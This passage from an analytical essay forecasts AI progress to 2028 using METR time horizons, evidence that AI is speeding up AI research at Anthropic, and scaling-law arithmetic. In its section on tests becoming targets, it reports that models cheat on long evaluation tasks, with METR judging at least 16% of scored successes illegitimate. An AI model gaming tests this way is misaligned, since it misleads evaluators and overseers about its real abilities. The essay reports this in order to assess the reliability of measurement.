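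An error in the starting horizon shifts every milestone by the same number of months. If the true horizon is lower by a factor *k*, a milestone comes *d* × log₂ *k* months later, where *d* is the doubling time in months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would delay it by five months at the fast rate and about eight at the slow one. An error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds. METR's range for the trend since 2023 implies a 23-fold to 113-fold increase in the horizon by December 2028.

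This kind of extrapolation has been fairly tested at least once. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave 15 to 40 hours as her likely range. By early March she thought the forecast "much too conservative". If Todd's conversion is about right, the year is ending above her central figure but inside her range, so the 2019 to 2025 trend was too slow. It could be too slow again, since The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

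### Other tests and the mathematics of autumn 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores rose more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in November 2026.

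These scores show how quickly models can master a test designed to be too hard for them, but they can't sensibly be extended to 2028, because a model that has gone from 1% to 70% on a test in eight months has almost no room left to improve on it. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Unsolved problems in mathematics don't have a ceiling of that kind. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude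 to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, was also proved in November.

Sceptics rightly say that trends can stop, but extrapolating a trend can also produce a forecast that is far too low. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been solved in the previous six months. The record for a whole year had been four. Someone extending that record from the end of 2025 would have forecast at most two in six months, too low by a factor of at least 16.

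### The choice of success rate

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR offers no data at 95% or 99%. The objection has force, because Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Over two years, the same doubling times would turn those four hours into one working week or six, depending on which is used, while the 50% horizon would reach a month or half a year.

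The curve calculated above, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, implies a 99% horizon of about 45 seconds. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from most of the data, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Even so, the gap between the two horizons shows that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of dependability.

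This matters less when a computer can check the answer, as in a formal proof, because a model that fails half the time can try again. But if a person has to read all of the output to find out whether it is right, a 50% success rate may save no time.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so on its tasks, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date without changing the slope of the trend. An 80% horizon that grew more slowly than the 50% horizon would indicate a real error in the extrapolation, and records of actual office work provide slight evidence of this.

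### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR has listed the ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* builds a critique on that list. A computer scores every task, which rules out most questions of taste. No task involves other people or agents, and few limit the resources a model may use or penalize mistakes. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran the tests.

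OpenAI has published success rates for AI agents on work its own researchers gave them, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

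These figures are enough for a crude version of METR's method. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range and drawing a logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

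The 50% horizon on messy work grew nearly as fast as it did on METR's tasks, from a much lower level, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two more years at these rates would bring the 50% horizon to about a week and a half of work and the 80% horizon to about 40 minutes. But two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, real progress was faster than these rates.

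Naam reaches a similar result from the more detailed data. His adjusted time horizons for 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The capability index would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He argues that the gap is widening. If it were constant, a factor of 33 would amount to five doublings and delay any milestone by 20 months at the fast rate or about three years at the slow one. A widening gap is worse for the developers' forecast because no fixed delay would correct it. Companies could settle the question by giving every new model the same set of real assignments, with their messy details left in.

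Outside the laboratories, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

### Tests that become targets

AI companies have competed to beat one another's time horizons, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported in April, and investors also watch the chart. That gives developers a reason to train for the kind of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model can greatly lengthen its measured time horizon by succeeding at a few long tasks, whether through luck or overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the test instead of the skill).

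Models themselves also cheat. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR corrects the scores when it catches cheating, but not every developer reviews its results as carefully. In a milder case, GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 30 points because much of the result depends on the setup around the model.

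If training for the test explained most of the trend, models would do much worse on tasks of the same kind that no developer had seen. METR keeps some of its tasks private partly for this reason. The new mathematical proofs are good evidence against this explanation, at least in mathematics, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist.

### From long tasks to all cognitive tasks

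A one-year horizon, even if measured perfectly, would apply only to software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, which suggests that fields with shorter horizons will follow the same path later. If software reaches a one-year horizon, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter will need another 6.6 doublings to reach it. If software starts from 35 hours today and both horizons double every four months, software reaches one year in late 2028 and the other field in early 2031. If they double every seven months, the dates are spring 2030 and spring 2034.

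That calculation fails for any ability that isn't improving, and the critics say some aren't. The best place to look for them is work whose quality no program can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet on METR's grading scale for evaluation design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Two grades show improvement but can't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecast of AGI under Hassabis's definition depends on these tasks, and they don't yet have a trend to extrapolate.

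## Judging whether AI will speed up AI research

The trend lines for 2028 assume that progress continues at its recent rate. The shortest forecasts assume that it will speed up as AI systems take over building better AI systems, which researchers call AI R&D automation. If those forecasts are right, a company could reach AGI sooner than one would predict from its chip purchases, and the critics' calculations about GPUs would matter less.

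### The feedback argument

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it might be only one to two years until one generation of AI could build the next by itself. By September he thought the process was "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that better AI systems act as extra researchers, who then produce still better AI systems. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people did most of the work at each step. Now AI is doing a growing share of it. Better software can also be used almost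 immediately, while a better chip takes years to manufacture and install. An "intelligence explosion" would compress years of progress into months or less, and in theory improvements in software alone could cause one.

AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands the leading companies employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a time limit of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as an expert and needs no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's computing power, much of which now serves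 customers.

Four things could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Discoveries may get harder to make, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as three-month training runs, are slow whoever does them. Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome all four, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also expect that by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that last months, but they get that date by extending the fastest of METR's time-horizon trends, a doubling about every three months.

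OpenAI aimed to have an AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but it is hard to judge whether OpenAI met the target because the term "research assistant" doesn't specify how capable the system must be. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had reported by May that practically every part of the company used AI assistance, and that agents helped to train and evaluate future models. But in September its GPT-6 model still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Whether OpenAI met the target therefore depends on whether an assistant must debug as reliably as the people it assists. The Indian Express reported that the company told the public it was "making strong progress" towards the 2028 target.

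### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic grades its research and engineering work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 Claude did 1% of this work with people giving it no more than broad oversight, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's figures and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year.

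Companies hand over the easiest work first, so a quick rise to 26% does not show that the rest will follow at the same speed. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. If the quality of a research programme depends mainly on choosing the right goals, AI could do most of the work without speeding up progress much.

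Measuring the speed-up directly is difficult. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. AI has improved a lot since then, but METR had to redesign its follow-up study because so many programmers had adopted AI that the sample was no longer representative. In early 2026 it instead surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

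### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and was published on November 5. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces much of it. METR's staff saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

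Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which produced the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

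METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If both numbers are right, the use of AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other causes account for the rest of the acceleration.

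The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might make twelve charts in the time one used to take, but eleven of them may be charts nobody needed before.

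The assessment has several weaknesses:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the improvement in other work.
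- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.
- METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted.

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. It also seems to have expected a smaller effect than it found, so the result is less likely to reflect what its team wanted to find. Zvi writes that the result surprised the team, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

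Test scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Progress sped up on three of its four measures but not on the fourth, which was based on a programming test with few attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for those conditions. Some of Anthropic's recent gain could likewise come from one good new training method. METR partly allowed for this, since it thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

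Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because this is partly a forecast, it adds little to METR's measurements.

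### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems and experiments "research taste". It matters because AI that chooses experiments well needs less compute to make the same discovery. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure research taste separately from programming skill. The AI model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

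The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempt, so it needed about 43% of the GPU time to reach the same score. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be slight. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a person.

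This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be right, because if the last hours of an attempt add little, a model can reach the experts' score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead of them. For AI research as a whole, the efficiency trend matters more if progress comes from many routine improvements, and the trend in final scores matters more if progress depends on results that people could not have reached.

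Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate, which was based on eight small tasks with quick feedback, into a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project. The model's median date for superintelligence moved 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive, but it shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their inputs.

AI does worse when it has to judge research before anyone has run an experiment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. A model could lose marks for being right when the experts were wrong, because the test measures agreement with their preferences rather than research results. Still, this test comes closer to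 choosing goals, which Anthropic says Claude finds difficult.

### Whether experiments limit the gain

Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by ten while the compute available for experiments stays the same. The effect on research output depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which for two equally important inputs is

Y = L^0.5 × K^0.5

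where *Y* is output, *L* is labour and *K* is compute. If *L* rises tenfold and *K* does not change, *Y* rises by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. If the two must be used in fixed proportion, like drivers and lorries, output does not rise at all, because the new researchers have no experiments to run.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and between 0 and 1 for the cases in between. The table applies the standard formula, again with equal weights.

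| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output. So the millions of AI researchers in the feedback argument could transform research or barely change it, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

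Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate in 2025, from data on AI companies, how easily research labour can replace compute, and their two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. When they counted research compute on its own, labour seemed to replace it easily. When they counted it relative to the size of the largest training runs, the two seemed to be needed in much closer to fixed proportions. The second approach makes sense if an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of a frontier model to reveal anything about it. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion.

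Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions.

TasteVal gives the optimists some support, because a researcher who needs less than half the compute can run more than twice as many useful experiments, even under fixed proportions. But 40 hours on one H100, at the speed assumed earlier for a GPU, is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of a frontier training run, so the result doesn't show whether AI can predict which small findings will hold up at full scale.

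METR's figures allow a rough check on the table. If compute growth did not speed up, better methods must have supplied all of the extra progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which means methods had supplied a little under half of the progress. If that share is rounded to half, methods had to improve 2.8 times as fast for total progress to run 1.9 times as fast. If 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone made methods improve about 2.4 times as fast.

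Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would take about six times the labour. Anthropic's employees reported roughly that figure in the polls a few months before they reported 12. The match is probably luck, given how poor the polls are, and compute for experiments may also have grown faster. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks would be the natural place to check, but Anthropic redacted it. Still, the calculation shows that a twelvefold claim from staff can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company.

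### Whether progress would feed on itself

AI could speed up research once without making progress accelerate continually. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add more to the research workforce than the next improvement requires in extra effort. Researchers express this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all of the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows.

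In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality *A* improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, and *r* is λ divided by β.

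Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Their estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at the original pace then takes about five weeks.

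*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a later estimate that implies slower acceleration. It covers only how efficiently models run, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. This efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the tenfold acceleration arrives after about seven years instead of 17 months. The 1.07 figure leaves out gains in the models' ability, which would add to the effect.

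Both values of *r* are above 1, but the data can't exclude values below 1. The 90% intervals for two of Ho and Whitfill's three areas extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also all come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some improvements in method may have worked only because of that growth. If so, *r* would be lower for a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which have been large.

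This applies only once AI does all or nearly all of the research. Chan and colleagues cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) for the view that the productivity gains were not yet large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though newer systems were probably getting close.

### Bottlenecks nobody has found yet

Hattiangadi and co-authors objected in November 2026 that unknown bottlenecks make such forecasts speculative. An estimate can allow for limits researchers have thought of, such as compute or data, but nobody can quantify a limit that researchers have missed.

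A task that AI can't do could limit how much it speeds up research, even if the task now takes so little of a researcher's day that nobody thinks of it as a bottleneck. In the LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a reader considered researchers who spend half their time coding. If every project also needs the other half of their work, and nothing speeds that up, free and instant code would at most double their output. If the part AI can't do is a tenth of the work, their output could rise at most tenfold.

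According to METR's assessment, progress at Anthropic has already sped up, so no hidden bottleneck prevented that speedup. METR also looked at algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

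We would also expect to see the measured acceleration whether growth eventually explodes or levels off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like the start of an explosion. Genewein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, note that this kind of feedback usually ends in an S-shaped curve because some friction slows growth long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows at what point this will happen in AI research.

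So the objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress will become ten or a hundred times faster, but a weaker reason to doubt the doubling that METR has already measured. The next year should help show which view is right. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising, to well above 26%, but the pace of improvement stays at about twice the old one, something other than labour is limiting it.

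### Bending the trend lines

At 1.9 times the old pace, two years produce as much progress as 3.8 years would have before. The table shows how acceleration changes the forecast for a milestone that would have been four years away at the old pace, in December 2030.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Old-pace progress by December 2028 | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 years | December 2030 |
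| 1.3 times | 2.6 years | January 2030 |
| 1.9 times | 3.8 years | January 2029 |
| 3 times | 6 years | April 2028 |

METR's range therefore moves the date by 11 months to two years and eight months. Adding this correction to a trend line that already includes the past year's faster progress would count the same gain twice. The correction is also based on one company and on tasks that a computer can check. For work that depends on judgement, the first row may still be right.

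The acceleration also weakens the argument that progress must stop when companies can no longer multiply their compute. If better methods supplied half of the old progress and now improve 2.8 times as fast, AI would keep improving at 1.4 times the old pace even with no growth in compute. That holds only if researchers can keep finding better methods without ever-larger experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether they can.

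## Calculating what more compute buys

The critics base their objection on how little each increase in compute seems to improve a model. Researchers have measured the improvement since 2020, mostly by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results.

### Two scaling laws

A language model works through text one token at a time, giving a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A model with a loss of 1.8 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−1.8, or about 17%.

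Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights) and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

*L* is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, *C* is the training compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and *C₀* is a constant fitted to the data. The constant cancels out when comparing two runs, so the compute needed to halve the loss depends only on the exponent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰, times as much compute, which is about a million times. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-authored the paper.

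The curve can't continue for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because it would eventually reach a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor, using more than 400 models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since several different words often make sense in the same place. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and by limited training text, and together they make up the reducible part of the loss. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

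Turning this into a law about compute takes one more step. Training uses about 6*ND* FLOP, so for a fixed budget a bigger model means less text. The best split is the one where shifting a little compute either way no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two penalties then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the reducible part is proportional to

C^−γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β) ≈ 0.154

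Halving the reducible part therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90 times the compute.

### A million times or 90 times

The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. The million-fold figure is for halving the total loss, which is probably impossible. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula with a floor gives a total loss of 1.80, of which only 0.11 is reducible. Halving the total loss would take it to 0.90, far below the floor of 1.69, so under this formula no amount of compute would be enough.

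| Increase in compute | Fall in total loss (Kaplan) | Fall in reducible loss (Hoffmann) | Fall in total loss from 1.80 (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 21% | 51% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 88% | 5.3% |

A critic can quote the last column and an optimist the one before it, though both columns describe the same models. Neither column shows what the models can do, because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, and no comparable law connects the loss to useful abilities.

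Small changes in loss can matter a great deal, though. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Their formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.94 and Gopher's at 1.99, a difference of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The field had been following Kaplan's advice to use most of any increase in compute for bigger models. That advice came partly from a flaw in the experiments, which used the same training schedule regardless of how much text a model would be trained on.

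The figure of 90 is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data and found that the published formula fit them poorly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different set of text and got an exponent of 0.353 for both size and data, which gives 51 times instead of 90 by the arithmetic above.

Extrapolation adds more doubt. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions were poor, and got worse as the difference in compute grew. The largest run in Hoffmann's fixed-compute experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 33,000 times less than the run in the table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends treating any such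 law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem. That seems right. The shape of the curve is much better established than any particular multiple calculated from it.

### Altman's log rule

The developers accept the curve that critics describe. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". In symbols, I = k log C, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence.

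The rule also fits Hoffmann's law if intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, because each tenfold increase in compute then cuts that loss by 30%. But Altman didn't specify a unit of intelligence, so nobody can test the rule.

His case for spending the money also depends on two claims: that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that steady increases in intelligence have "super-exponential" value. Suppose each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If it is worth 20 times as much, a company should keep spending for as long as it can borrow, but if it is worth only five times as much, the company should stop unless cheaper hardware makes up the difference. The argument therefore depends on how fast value grows relative to cost, and the essay gives no evidence for that ratio.

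METR's time horizons allow a crude estimate. If a task is worth the wages of the person who would otherwise do it, a task twice as long is worth twice as much. If the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time doubles every four months, the value of the longest such task grows eightfold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. So far, value has grown faster than compute, which favours Altman. But better methods produced part of that gain, and the calculation ignores the cost of running the model on the task.

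OpenAI later published a pair of charts in which its compute and its revenue both tripled every year. When a reader raised them in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, found the match suspiciously neat. He suggested that revenue may determine how much compute OpenAI can afford, rather than compute determining revenue. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue. That is a fair criticism of charts from a company raising money, but it doesn't show that the value of better models grows slowly.

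### The cost of a GPT generation

Ord makes the most careful version of the objection. He accepts that AI has improved remarkably and is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, but he objects to how much compute the improvement has taken. By his count, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each improvement was obvious to anyone who used the models, but 70 times the resources should produce an obvious improvement in almost anything.

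Under Hoffmann's law, a "GPT generation", which uses 70 times the compute of the last, cuts the reducible loss by 48%. The industry has already paid for two such increases in a row. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a third takes about three years.

Companies may choose to stop paying for more compute before they run out of money. OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and had withdrawn it from the public by July. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) is by an engineer who supported the training of a massive model at Microsoft. The engineer recalls that GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as OpenAI's mainstream model and infers that it needed about 15 times as many GPUs to run. A reasoning model released a few months earlier had impressed people more and, as far as the engineer can tell, came from a smaller and older supercomputer. The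 engineer concludes that the scaling laws failed at that point.

That conclusion is too strong. Ord puts GPT-4.5 at ten times the compute of its predecessor, which should give about half a GPT generation of improvement. OpenAI got roughly that much, so the scaling law held well enough. Customers did not think the improvement was worth the price when a cheaper kind was available.

Ord himself expects progress to slow rather than stop. In the Tremlett and Ord discussion, he guessed that compute scaling would be about half as important to AI progress in future as it has been since 2020. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows no slowdown by the autumn on well-specified tasks, but METR attributed most of the acceleration there to AI's help with research, so the assessment does little to refute a claim about the effect of compute.

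### A wall in a test with a ceiling

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) claims that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. The paper plots models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against their training compute and fits an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95%. Shukla uses a score of 90% as a proxy for AGI and calculates that beyond about 10²⁷ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute would add less than one percentage point.

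Scores on any test capped at 100% have to flatten eventually, whether or not ability does. Suppose that a model's odds of answering correctly triple with each tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 50%, its score rises to 75%, 90%, 96.4% and then 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 points to about 2, so on a plot progress would seem to be stopping, even though the odds still triple at every step. Errors in the answer key make the curve flatten even sooner.

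The details of the calculation weaken the argument. Shukla fitted the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't show that a curve has the right shape. The paper takes its exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula, but that exponent describes the effect of model size, and the one for compute is about 0.15. The curve also reaches the supposed AGI level at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in a recent frontier run, so by the paper's own measure scale has already produced AGI. Nobody believes that, so an exam score is a poor stand-in for AGI.

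Shukla partly concedes the point, saying that every flattening graph looks like the end of progress "right before the next axis gets invented". In 2024 and 2025 companies found two new axes, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Companies at first used very little compute for this stage. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero this way, 3.75% of what it had used for pre-training.

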